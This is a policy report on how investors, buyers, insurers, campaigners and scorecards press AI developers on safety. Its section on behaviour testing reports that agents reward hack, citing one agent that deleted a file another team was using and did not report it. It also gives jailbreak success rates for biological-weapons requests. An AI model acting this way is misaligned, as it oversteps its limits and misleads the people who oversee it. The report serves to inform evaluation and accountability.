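Large investors usually talk to a company in private before they vote against it. Amazon says it has met 66 of its 100 largest outside shareholders since the start of 2025, and that independent directors took part in talks with owners of more than 22% of its shares. In such meetings, a fund manager can ask who on the board reads the results of dangerous-capability tests, and the company can answer more frankly than it would in public. Outsiders rarely learn what either side said, so there is little evidence of what these talks achieve on AI.

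The SEC has also made investors more careful in these talks. In February 2025 its staff suggested that large shareholders who press management too hard might lose the right to report their holdings on a shorter form. Zepralka and colleagues say that many index funds changed how they talk to companies as a result. These funds are among the biggest owners of Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft.

Selling shares in protest is simpler but usually less effective, because someone else buys them and the company loses no money. The sale hurts the company only if so many investors join that the share price falls, which makes raising money more expensive and lowers the value of employees' shares. This would have little effect on Alphabet, which pays for much of its AI work from its profits. A company that needs hundreds of billions of dollars from outside is more vulnerable, and investors would put more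 pressure on it by refusing to buy new shares than by selling existing ones. Investors who sell also give up the right to vote and to file proposals.

Shareholders can sue when a company has misled them, for example by announcing a safety test that it never ran. They can also sue directors on the company's behalf for failing to oversee it, which is called a *derivative suit*. These suits are hard to win because courts don't want to punish directors for every bad decision. But a settlement can bind a company in a way that a shareholder vote can't. The filers of the AI oversight proposal at Alphabet cite a recent shareholder settlement as a warning. This is apparently the 2025 settlement in which Alphabet, accused of breaking competition law, agreed to spend $500 million over ten years on compliance and to create a board committee for risk.

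That case had nothing to do with AI safety, and it followed years of government lawsuits that gave the shareholders much of their evidence. A similar suit over AI would probably need a serious incident and records showing that directors ignored warnings. The quarterly reports that directors get under SB 53 will make it harder for them to claim nobody told them.

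## Buyers and insurers

A customer who wants an AI company to change can refuse to sign a contract, whereas a shareholder has to win over other shareholders. Large buyers have the most leverage just before a contract starts, when the seller has the most to lose by resisting their demands.

### How a purchase condition spreads

Suppose a hospital group will consider bids for an AI system only from developers that pay an independent firm to test their models every year for dangerous medical advice. The tests cost $3 million and the contract would bring a developer $2 million in profit, so the developer doesn't bid. Two more hospital groups of the same size then copy the condition word for word. The three contracts together would bring in $6 million in profit, so the developer pays for the tests. Showing the results to a fourth customer costs it almost nothing, and rivals that want the same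 customers need the tests too.

The hospital groups' identical wording matters a lot. If each group had asked for a slightly different test, the developer might have faced a bill of $9 million and turned all three down. Even a flawed published standard helps buyers because they can all copy its wording. In *Global group of experts advises on concrete steps*, Arai and Jankovic summarise the Certification Working Group's advice that governments and other organisations with large budgets could create demand for certified AI this way, even by informally signalling a preference.

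Some buyers also require suppliers to impose a condition on their own suppliers. This works badly when a small company buys from a very large one. Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause* gives the example of a 200-person company that sells a document analysis tool to the US Department of Veterans Affairs. Under a draft federal rule from March 2026, this company would have had to vouch for the developer of the underlying model, whose standard online terms it can't negotiate.

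A developer can also meet one customer's requirement by making a special version for that customer, which leaves its other products unchanged. Extra filters on a hospital's chatbot, for example, do nothing for the developer's other customers. A requirement about model weights is harder to limit to one customer, because the same weights often serve many.

### Clauses a buyer can ask for

A bank, ministry or hospital group could start from something like this:

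1. The supplier holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate whose scope includes training, internal testing and internal use of its models. It gives us the certificate and the statement of applicability.
2. An independent auditor examines the supplier's safety and security practices every year, at AAL-1 or higher, and we may read the full report in confidence.
3. The supplier tells us within 72 hours when it discovers a serious safety or security incident involving any of its models, released or not.
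4. The supplier gives us its dangerous-capability test results 30 days before it moves us to a new model. It tells us within seven days if it weakens a safeguard.
5. The supplier protects the weights of the models we use to RAND's SL3, and an outside security firm confirms this every year.
6. If the supplier breaks any of these terms, we may stop using the service at once and stop paying. The supplier also covers our costs of moving to another one, up to 25% of the contract's value.

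The certificate is the easiest of these to get, since most leading developers already have one, so a buyer does better to bargain over its scope. One audit report that every customer can read is more realistic than a right for each buyer to send in its own inspectors. That right would be of little use to most buyers, who wouldn't know what to look for, and a developer with thousands of customers could hardly admit them all.

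The third clause mentions unreleased models because a contract limited to the purchased product would not have covered the Hugging Face break-in. The clause on the security level is probably the hardest to win. A buyer that fails to win it could still ask the supplier for a date by which it will reach that level.

Without the sixth clause, a supplier could break the other five and lose nothing until the contract came up for renewal. A small customer is unlikely to get any of these clauses alone, but it could ask for them through a purchasing group.

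### What the US government requires

Several of the numbers in the model clauses come from a real contract. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for US federal agencies, put a new AI clause into effect on October 19, 2026. It applies when the government buys a chatbot, an agent or a similar tool that handles government data. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the government may run automated tests of the model for safety, truthfulness and bias, and may suspend its use at any time. Contractors have seven days to report a material change that weakens the model's guardrails. If the government ends a contract because the contractor is at fault, the contractor pays at most 25% of the order toward the cost of removing the system.

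Contractors must also report a material violation of the clause within 72 hours, according to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). The clause overrides any conflicting terms of service, a condition that few private customers could get a frontier developer to accept.

Brundage and colleagues had recommended that governments require frontier AI audits when they buy AI, with the strictest requirements in fields such as health and defence. GSA instead reserved the right to do its own testing. A June draft allowed it not to disclose its benchmarks in advance, which makes it hard for developers to train models to pass them. But such tests don't cover the security of model weights or the internal use of models, which an audit could. The final clause also generally excludes AI that contractors use only internally.

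Businesses rarely publish their contracts, so it is much harder to know what they require of AI developers. Developers advertise their certificates to business customers, which suggests that many of those customers ask for them.

### When the buyer wants fewer limits

GSA's first draft, published on March 6, 2026, would have pushed developers in the opposite direction. It would have given the government a licence to use a system "for any lawful Government purpose" and barred the system from refusing a request because of the vendor's own policies (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*). Contractors objected to the draft on many grounds, and GSA dropped both provisions in June.

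The Pentagon had already made a similar demand of Anthropic, with much harsher consequences. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The company kept its bans on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes the sequence of events from a court opinion:

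- **January 2026:** Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts.
- **February 24:** He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company until February 27 to accept.
- **February 26:** Anthropic refused.
- **March 3:** Hegseth formally declared the use of Claude in the department's systems a significant supply chain risk.
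- **March 6:** The department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

The Pentagon argues that a supplier's restrictions could endanger a military operation. The appeals court that sided with the Pentagon took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly". Anthropic replies that AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance violates fundamental rights.

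Any buyer, especially an army, may reasonably worry that a product will stop working at a critical moment. But the Pentagon could have addressed that worry by buying from another company, such as OpenAI, which was willing to sell to it. The designation also bars defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon. The Pentagon's best argument for this is that contractors' systems feed into its own, so the risk would remain if only the department stopped using Claude.

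Courts have disagreed about whether the designation was legal, partly because Hegseth relied on two different laws. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation as "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). She also blocked a government-wide ban on Anthropic and an order that barred military contractors from doing any business with it. On September 25, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one and rejected the claim of retaliation (Reuters, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*).

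On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse (2026) wrote on November 20 in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree, because since 2018 it has reversed rulings that favored the government in three major cases.

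Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, at least ten times the value of the contract it had signed. Unlike an ordinary customer, a government can frighten off other customers as well as withdraw its own money, so refusing its demands costs much more, whether it wants more safeguards or fewer. Anthropic could afford to refuse because investors were eager to fund it, but a smaller developer might have given in.

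### The campaign to quit ChatGPT

Refusing the Pentagon also won Anthropic some customers. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal on February 28, and many people deleted ChatGPT that day. Activists had already started a boycott campaign called QuitGPT after public records showed that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had each given $12.5 million to a political group supporting Donald Trump, according to TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott*.

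In *Raving Against the Machine*, an organiser told psstpsst that OpenAI's executives must promise to stop giving money to Trump and to the technology industry's political funds, and that the company must refuse to let anyone use its AI for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous weapons. The campaign will end only when someone has verified that OpenAI has met these demands, which gives the company a reason to concede. None of the demands concerns testing models or securing their weights, so the campaign provides little evidence of whether consumers would boycott a company over those issues.

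The campaign's figures are a poor guide to how many customers OpenAI lost. By June it claimed that four million people had taken action. According to Tom's Guide's *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT*, that number combines website signatures, shares on social media and app usage data, so it could include people who shared a post and kept using ChatGPT. Even if all 2.5 million people in an earlier claim had left, they would have been less than 0.3% of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users.

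The app analytics firm Sensor Tower published independent data on the first few days. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) reports that American uninstalls of ChatGPT were 295% higher on February 28 than the day before. One-star reviews rose by 775%. Claude reached the top of Apple's American app chart, and on March 2 Americans downloaded it more often than ChatGPT for the first time.

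The number of people using ChatGPT changed much less. Its daily users in the United States fell by 13% on that Saturday and another 5% on the Sunday, but people may use it less at weekends anyway. Compared with the previous week, the fall was only 2%. Worldwide, daily users rose by 3% on the Monday. ChatGPT's mobile audience was still 60 times as large as Claude's, so the rush of new customers to Claude had little effect on ChatGPT's user numbers.

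ChatGPT later lost market share, falling below 50% for the first time in June, although it still had over a billion monthly users (Hale, 2026, *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time*). The boycott probably explains little of this, because many consumers were choosing Gemini from Google, which had by then signed its own military deal.

*Paid AI customers switch providers as new models appear* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes a study of American card payments, which found that 2.9% of consumers were paying for an AI service from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI in April. These customers often switch or cancel, which makes it easy for an individual to join a boycott but hard for management to notice one among the ordinary cancellations. Campaigners could make a boycott more visible by asking people to give it as their reason when they cancel.

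### How insurers press

An insurer has a more direct interest in a customer's safety than most campaigners do, because it pays when something goes wrong. Before it offers cover, it can ask how the applicant uses AI, such as whether a person approves payments made by an AI agent. It can charge less to companies with good answers, require regular tests, or add an *exclusion*, a term naming losses it won't pay for.

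Some insurance is tied to a standard. AIUC, for example, certifies AI agents against the AIUC-1 standard and insures the agents it certifies. If its tests are too easy, it will pay more claims, a penalty that an ordinary certifier doesn't face. But it also earns money from certification, and very strict tests would drive applicants away. Which incentive is stronger probably depends on how much of the possible loss AIUC would bear itself.

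Most of the recent insurance news is about exclusions. *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that a standard exclusion for generative AI is already on thousands of American general liability policies. These policies cover businesses when outsiders sue them for injury, damage and certain other harms. The ISO in the title is an insurance organisation that supplies standard policy wording, not the body behind ISO/IEC 42001. In August, *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reported 2,369 records of such exclusions in force, and no replacement cover from insurers whose products state regulators approve.

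Lucas (2026) reports in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* that similar exclusions are spreading to professional liability policies, and that most policyholders haven't checked. In September, most insurers' policies still neither explicitly covered nor excluded AI, according to *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026). Disputes can arise whether a policy omits AI or excludes it. For example, if a competitor sues over an advertisement that a company drafted with AI and an employee edited, the company and its insurer could argue for years about whether AI caused the loss. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, expects many disputes over the new wording.

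These exclusions mostly affect businesses that use AI, but they could lead to pressure on developers. A business that knows it must now pay for its chatbot's mistakes itself has a reason to ask the developer for better testing, or for a promise to cover the loss.

An insurer that requires tests gives its customer a way to become safer, but one that excludes AI altogether has no further reason to care how the customer uses it. Erin Kenneally, whose company sells data to help insurers price AI risk, says that insurers are excluding AI from policies faster than they are adding cover for it. She has an interest in saying so, but the spread of exclusions is consistent with her claim. Hinton (2026), who interviewed her for *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*, also reports that standard cybersecurity controls didn't help in 92% of AI incidents. If that is roughly right, insurers can't judge AI risk with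 the questions they already ask about hacking.

### Why catastrophes are hard to insure

Insurance works best when losses are frequent and unrelated. If an insurer covered 10,000 businesses, each with a 1% chance per year of an AI failure that costs $1 million, it would expect about 100 claims a year, or $100 million. If the failures were unrelated, it would hardly ever see more than 130 claims in a year, so it could set a price and keep enough money in reserve.

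If all 10,000 businesses used the same model, and there were a 1% chance each year of a flaw making it fail everywhere at once, the expected loss would still be $100 million a year. But the insurer would pay nothing in most years and owe $10 billion in a year when the model failed. Selling more of these policies would only increase that loss. Insurers have good reason to worry about this because a few developers supply the models behind many products.

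Insurers also have too little data on rare events to set a price. If the chance of a $10 billion disaster is 1 in 1,000 per year, the expected cost is $10 million a year. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, it is $1 million. Ten years without a disaster would hardly help an insurer decide between these estimates, because the chance of that happening is 99.0% in the first case and 99.9% in the second. An insurer can correct a bad initial guess about an ordinary risk as claims come in, but its first useful data on a catastrophe may come from a claim that bankrupts it.

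Insurers therefore limit how much they will pay, which also gives them less reason to press for prevention. Suppose a developer's policy pays at most $50 million, and the chance of a $10 billion disaster is 1 in 1,000 each year. The insurer's expected loss is $50,000 a year, far less than the $300,000 or more that even an AAL-1 audit costs. An insurer that demanded the audit anyway could lose the developer to a competitor that didn't. If the disaster happened, the developer would have to cover the other $9.95 billion until its money ran out, and the victims or the government would bear the rest.

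Insurers are thus much more likely to improve how agents handle payments and customer data than to prevent a catastrophe. Governments could strengthen insurers' role. Brundage and colleagues want governments to decide quickly on insurers' requests to exclude AI, and to buy only from frontier companies that have explicit AI cover. Two of the paper's authors work for AIUC, which would gain from such a rule, but the rule would still be useful because an insurer that has accepted the risk has a reason to inspect the developer. A buyer that adopts it should state the minimum amount of cover and the kinds of harm it must include. Otherwise, a developer could comply with a small policy that excludes the harms the buyer is worried about.

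## Public campaigns and company scorecards

Most campaigners, unlike large buyers and insurers, have no contract with an AI company in which to set out their demands. Animal welfare groups have spent more than a decade refining a way to press companies without contracts, and they track what companies promise and whether they deliver.

### The steps of a corporate campaign

Suppose a group wants AI developers to publish their safety tests sooner. A campaign modelled on the animal groups' would go roughly like this:

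1. The group picks one company, preferably a famous one with many products. Google has phones, a search engine and office software to protect as well as a chatbot.
2. It writes one demand that a stranger could check, such as publishing a safety report on the day the public can first use a new model.
3. It asks in private. Some companies agree at this point, because the demand is cheap and nobody has attacked them yet.
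4. If the company refuses, the group goes public with petitions, protests and bad publicity, and keeps adding to them.
5. It stops when the company publishes a promise with a date in it.
6. When the date arrives, it checks, and names any company that is late.

The wording of a campaign's demand matters a great deal. Food companies readily promised to be "committed to animal welfare" but were much more reluctant to promise to meet a named guideline, because anyone could then show that they had failed to meet it.

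Campaigners can ask companies to commit to a standard that doesn't exist yet. Groups that wanted farmers to raise slower-growing chickens didn't know which breeds were best, so they got companies to promise to use, by 2024, whichever breeds a named certifier approved once university research was finished. An AI developer could similarly promise to test every new frontier model by methods that a named independent body will approve later, and to publish the results. This only works if campaigners and developers both trust that body, and it isn't obvious who it would be in AI.

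Organisations often divide the work between cooperation and pressure. Compassion in World Farming works with food companies as a partner, while The Humane League is willing to embarrass them, which makes the companies keener to talk to Compassion in World Farming.

### What the egg campaigns won

Between 2015 and 2018, campaigners got almost all the largest American and European retailers, fast-food chains and catering companies to promise to stop buying eggs from caged hens. Lewis Bollard of Open Philanthropy, a foundation that paid for much of this work, counted about 3,000 new corporate policies on farm animals over ten years. By about 2023, almost 1,000 companies had gone cage-free. That was 88% of the companies whose deadline had passed, so roughly 130 had missed theirs.

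That is a very good record for promises that no law required. But Bollard helped fund the movement whose successes he was counting, and a count of companies doesn't show how many hens left their cages. Some American states also banned the sale of eggs from caged hens, so part of the change would have happened anyway.

### Whether a campaign can cost an AI company enough

A former campaigner at The Humane League, who left to look into similar work on AI, doubted that the method would carry over. In the campaigner's experience, a company's decision depended on whether refusing would cost more than conceding. Switching to cage-free eggs raised a food company's costs for a single ingredient by perhaps 10% or 20%, which it could calculate in advance. An AI developer that falls behind its rivals might lose far more, with no obvious upper limit. When Microsoft added a chatbot to Bing, Google treated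 it as an emergency despite having over 90% of the search market.

The campaigner became less sure of this within a few weeks. If small delays hurt a company so much in a race, then a campaign that distracts its managers or puts off recruits hurts it too, so both sides of the comparison go up.

Competition makes some demands harder to meet than others. Publishing a document or dropping a gagging clause from its contracts barely sets a developer back in the race, while the bad publicity from refusing hurts as much as ever. If that is right, campaigns should win disclosures and contract changes fairly often and delays hardly ever. The short record so far fits this. Google DeepMind plans to amend its employment agreement after a former researcher's campaign, and there is no clear case of a public campaign delaying a frontier model.

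### How a scorecard is made

Scorecards do some of a campaign's work in advance. They show which company is behind, what its rivals already do, and whether anything has changed since last year. Four of them cover most of the leading developers:

- Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies' safety practices as a whole.
- The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, describe, scores how much companies disclose.
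- SaferAI, a nonprofit, rates published safety frameworks. Its staff set out the method and results in Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*.
- Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by a security company, tests how models behave.

| | AI Safety Index | Transparency Index | SaferAI | Gray Swan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
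| Measures | 37 indicators in six domains | 100 indicators | 65 criteria | 17 benchmarks |
| Evidence | Public documents, news reports and a survey of companies | Companies' own reports, or the team's research | The framework itself | Its own tests |
| Weighting | Reviewers choose within a domain; domains count equally | One point per indicator | Set weights | Separate results for each benchmark |
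| What a company can do about its score | Answer the survey | Write its own report and discuss the scoring | Check the quotes and reasons behind every score | Report an error |

A company's score can depend as much on how a scorecard weights its criteria as on the evidence. The Transparency Index gives one point for disclosing how much water was used in training and one for disclosing risk thresholds. In the AI Safety Index, seven experts give letter grades in the domains they know about, and a company's overall score is the average of its grades across six domains. The French developer Mistral came last, with 0.33 out of 4.3. Raising its information-sharing grade from D- to B would add about 0.38 points and lift its overall grade from F to D-, without making any model safer.

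The choice of indicators can also favour companies that agree with the publisher. Two of the ten indicators for information sharing are whether a company answered the institute's survey and whether it endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The institute campaigns for such a ban. The panel includes respected academics such as Stuart Russell, but also the founders of the advocacy groups Encode and Evitable.

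Companies can dispute their scores. In 2023 the Transparency Index team sent each developer its draft scores to rebut, and since 2024 it has asked developers to write reports on themselves. Companies can also refuse to take part. Only 30% of the companies the team contacted in 2025 agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Five of nine companies answered the AI Safety Index survey in 2026, and xAI was among those that didn't for the first time.

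### The latest grades

The table shows the AI Safety Index grades from July 2026 and the previous edition, along with the latest change in the Transparency Index.

| Company | Safety Index, winter 2025 | Safety Index, summer 2026 | Transparency Index, 2024 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ (2.66) | Down 5 points |
| OpenAI | C+ | C (2.28) | Down 14 |
| Google DeepMind | C | C (2.01) | Down 6 (Google) |
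| Meta | D | D+ (1.32) | Down 29 |
| Z.ai | D | D- (0.88) | Not scored |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- (0.87) | New, 26 out of 100 |
| xAI | D | F (0.65) | New, 14 |
| DeepSeek | D | F (0.47) | New, 32 |
| Mistral | Not graded | F (0.33) | Down 37 |

Anthropic also came first in the original 2024 edition, with a C, while Meta failed, according to a forum post titled *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*. Anthropic led every domain in Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), but OpenAI has since overtaken it on risk assessment because OpenAI tests more broadly and uses outside evaluators. Every company's lowest or joint-lowest grade is for "existential safety", meaning plans for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, and no company scores above a D+ in it.

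One of the indicators puts developers of open models, such as Mistral, at a disadvantage. It measures whether a company stops customers from training the safeguards out of a model, which a company can hardly do if anyone can download the weights. But Mistral could still publish a full safety framework, which the institute also recommends.

The institute pairs its grades with recommendations, and campaigners could use some of them almost word for word. For example, it recommends that OpenAI remove its leaders' power to override the Safety Advisory Group, and anyone could check whether OpenAI had done so by reading the next Preparedness Framework. Its advice that Anthropic treat prevention as seriously as detection is much less useful to campaigners, because Anthropic could claim that it already does.

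The Transparency Index provides the best evidence that scorecards can change what companies do. The average score rose from 37 out of 100 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024. On average, each company published new information on 16.6 indicators. All eight developers scored in both editions improved; AI21 Labs gained 50 points and OpenAI gained one.

Most of this didn't last, and the average fell to 41 in 2025. The fall was partly because the team had made several indicators harder to satisfy, but some companies also stopped publishing information they had published before. AI21 Labs, for example, no longer disclosed how much computing power and energy it used for training. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, so very full disclosure is possible for at least one developer.

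Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but gain little from an excellent one. If so, scorecards may put most of their pressure on companies near the bottom, and improving the scores of those in the middle may require other methods.

SaferAI's scores are lower still. Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic's framework 34%, the best of twelve, and Cohere's 8%; the median was 18%. In SaferAI's ratings of July 2025, Anthropic scored 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%. Anthropic and Google DeepMind had scored higher in October 2024. SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026, so these figures describe the frameworks of 2025.

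Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 51%, almost three times the median. This helps campaigners because a company can't easily call a measure impractical when a competitor has already adopted it. For example, only Anthropic had documented anything like a dedicated executive risk officer, and appointing one wouldn't delay any model's release.

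The scorecards agree with each other, but they are less independent than they seem. The AI Safety Index takes its indicators for safety frameworks from SaferAI, though its own panel grades the companies. All three scorecards also depend heavily on what companies publish. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it has to assume official reports are truthful and that it can't assess how well companies protect their model weights.

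### Testing behaviour instead of policy

Gray Swan runs each new model through its own tests and keeps the questions private so that developers can't train on them. It doesn't grade company policies, so it doesn't need companies' cooperation to read them.

One test measures *reward hacking*, where an agent gets a good score by cheating instead of doing the job. The agent faces 25 scenarios, with five runs of each variant. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the example of an agent that was asked to free up space on a shared system, deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

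OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, the lowest rate of 20 models. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 both cheated in 4.1%, and xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9%, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). Google had the widest spread. Its Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and its Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%, the worst result. A single grade for Google would hide that difference from a customer choosing between the two models.

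Even a small chance of getting past a model's safeguards can be a problem, because users can try repeatedly. Gray Swan found that a single attempt to get help with biological weapons from GPT-6.2 Astra had a 2.9% chance of succeeding. If attempts were independent, somebody who tried 50 times would have a 1 − 0.971⁵⁰, or about 77%, chance of succeeding at least once. This is only a rough guide, because real attempts aren't independent and a developer may ban the user long before the fiftieth.

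Behaviour tests cover only models that outsiders can use, in situations the testers thought of. They don't show who inside the company could overrule a safety decision.

### One company, several rankings

OpenAI's results range from very good to rather bad across scorecards. Its newest model cheats least in Gray Swan's test, and the company ranks second of nine in the AI Safety Index. Among the six developers scored in all three editions of the Transparency Index, it fell from second in 2023 to the bottom two by 2025.

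These results are compatible, since a company can train a well-behaved model, have a fairly detailed safety policy and still keep quiet about its training data. A business that wants to give an agent access to its files should look first at Gray Swan's results, while an investor worried about how OpenAI makes decisions will learn more from the AI Safety Index.

None of these scores gave much warning of the Hugging Face break-in. The AI Safety Index stopped collecting evidence on June 3, about seven weeks before OpenAI disclosed the break-in. The closest thing to a warning was a recommendation that OpenAI evaluate the risks of using models internally before using them widely within the company. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that the grades don't certify how safely a model performs in use.

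### Campaigns against AI developers

PauseAI, a volunteer movement that wants a halt to the most advanced AI development, campaigned against Google DeepMind in 2025. Google had made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public on March 25 but did not publish a safety document until about three weeks later. That document was short, and a fuller one followed at the end of April. PauseAI argued that this broke the promises Google had made in Seoul. In June, dozens of its supporters staged a mock trial outside DeepMind's London office. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed a letter PauseAI had organised. They asked Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, to publish safety reports on a fixed timetable, and to name the outsiders who test its models.

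Google replied that it was keeping its commitments. It had called the March release experimental, which is why the definition of "deployed" mattered. That November, it published Gemini 3 Pro's model card, a summary of the model's abilities and safety tests, at launch. This was roughly what the protesters wanted, but Google never presented it as a concession, and new laws were pushing developers in the same direction. PauseAI also didn't get a dated promise that it could hold Google to for the next model.

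The Midas Project specialises in the monitoring step, watching AI companies' policy pages and publicising unannounced changes. In 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed it and several other nonprofits critical of the company, in connection with OpenAI's legal fight with Elon Musk. OpenAI said it wanted to know who was funding its critics. Answering a subpoena is a real expense for a very small organisation, so a company can also impose costs on a campaign.

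Other protesters have asked for a conditional pause. In September 2025 Michaël Trazzi went on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London office. He wanted its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, to declare that the company would stop developing frontier models if the other major developers did too. In March 2026 protesters in San Francisco marched to the offices of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI with a similar demand.

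By the summer the protesters had a version of what they wanted. Anthropic and OpenAI had each endorsed having the option to slow or pause, and Hassabis had said he would support a pause. The protests may have helped, but the companies were also under pressure from staff and scientists, and had fears of their own. The statements also have the weakness that egg campaigners learned to avoid. The Future of Life Institute points out that they don't define what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide, and that no company has agreed to move first. A campaign that wanted more could ask each company to publicly answer those three questions by a set date.

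### Present harms and future catastrophe

Groups that campaign on AI have long disagreed about which harms to focus on. Some work on existing harms, such as discrimination, surveillance, lost jobs and chatbots that encourage suicide, while others worry mainly about weapons of mass destruction or the loss of human control. When the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in March 2023, four researchers known for their work on the dangers of language models, including Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, replied that talk of hypothetical future minds drew attention away from people companies were already exploiting.

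In 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether warnings about AI catastrophes distract people from AI's present harms, in experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Participants who read about catastrophes became more concerned about them, but no less concerned about present harms. This is fairly good evidence about public opinion, but it doesn't settle whether groups focused on catastrophes and groups focused on present harms compete for the same grants or for senators' time.

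Campaign groups with different concerns have found it easier to work together lately. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), published in March, calls for keeping humans in charge of AI. Its backers include PauseAI and ControlAI, which focus on catastrophe, and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, which sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the American Federation of Teachers, the Congress of Christian Leaders, Progressive Democrats of America and the conservative Institute for Family Studies also back it. In February 2026, PauseAI marched past the London offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind with Pull the Plug, a group with a broader set of complaints.

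A teachers' union can reach people and politicians who would ignore a letter from an AI safety group. But broad coalitions usually make less precise demands, because a union, a church and a safety institute can agree on human control much more easily than on a specific standard such as RAND's SL3. The coalition's members also seem to target lawmakers more than companies. The Future of Life Institute launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for federal and state AI rules in early 2026.

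Demands for incident reporting, whistleblower protection and outside audits serve both camps, because these measures would help with chatbots that harm teenagers and with agents that escape from a test. The AI Safety Index has also moved toward serving both camps, adding indicators in 2026 for how companies respond to serious incidents and for military use of their models.

### Whether radical groups help moderate ones

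Radical campaigners can affect how a company treats moderate ones, which social scientists call the *radical flank effect*. The company may find the moderates easier to deal with by comparison, or it may decide that all its critics are extremists.

In two experiments, Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg (2022) told nearly 2,800 Americans about movements with a moderate group and a more radical one. Participants supported the moderates more when the other group used radical tactics, such as destroying property, because the moderates looked reasonable by comparison. Radical demands alone did not have this effect.

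A study of real protests suggests the same. Markus Ostarek and colleagues (2024) surveyed about 1,400 people in Britain before and after the climate group Just Stop Oil blocked London's orbital motorway in November 2022. Those who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate group. The study had no comparison group of people who had missed the news, so something else might have caused both changes.

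However, Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff found in 2020 that extreme protest tactics reduce public support for the movement that uses them. Moderate groups may gain support even as the movement as a whole loses it. A safety group that needs a company's cooperation to test its models could lose that cooperation if managers stop distinguishing it from more extreme groups.

PauseAI makes a radical demand, that the whole industry stop, but relies mostly on marches, letters and petitions. The experiments suggest that this combination is the least likely to make moderate groups look better. However, these studies measured public opinion, and managers may respond differently. A manager who thinks a government might impose a general halt could begin to see an outside audit as an attractive alternative.

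## Who takes part in writing the standards

A campaign that makes a company meet a standard achieves only as much as the standard requires, and a single word can change what it requires, like the "or" in AIUC-1's clause on guardrails. Most of the people who write standards in formal committees work for companies, often ones that will have to follow those standards.

### From proposal to vote

ISO and its European counterparts write a standard in roughly these steps:

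1. Somebody proposes a standard, and the body's members decide whether to start. In Europe, the European Commission can also request one to support a law.
2. A working group of experts writes drafts and argues over them, often for years.
3. National standards bodies, such as BSI in Britain, put the finished draft online and collect comments.
4. The experts go through the comments and accept, change or reject each proposed edit.
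5. The national bodies vote.
6. If the standard supports an EU law, the Commission decides whether to recognise it.

The experts try to reach consensus before the vote, which means that no important group still firmly opposes a substantial part of the text, even if some disagreement remains. According to *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025), recognised bodies then review these standards every few years, far less often than AI developers replace their models.

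The public comments late in the process, after the experts have settled most of the text. People who want to change more than a few words have to join the working group near the start.

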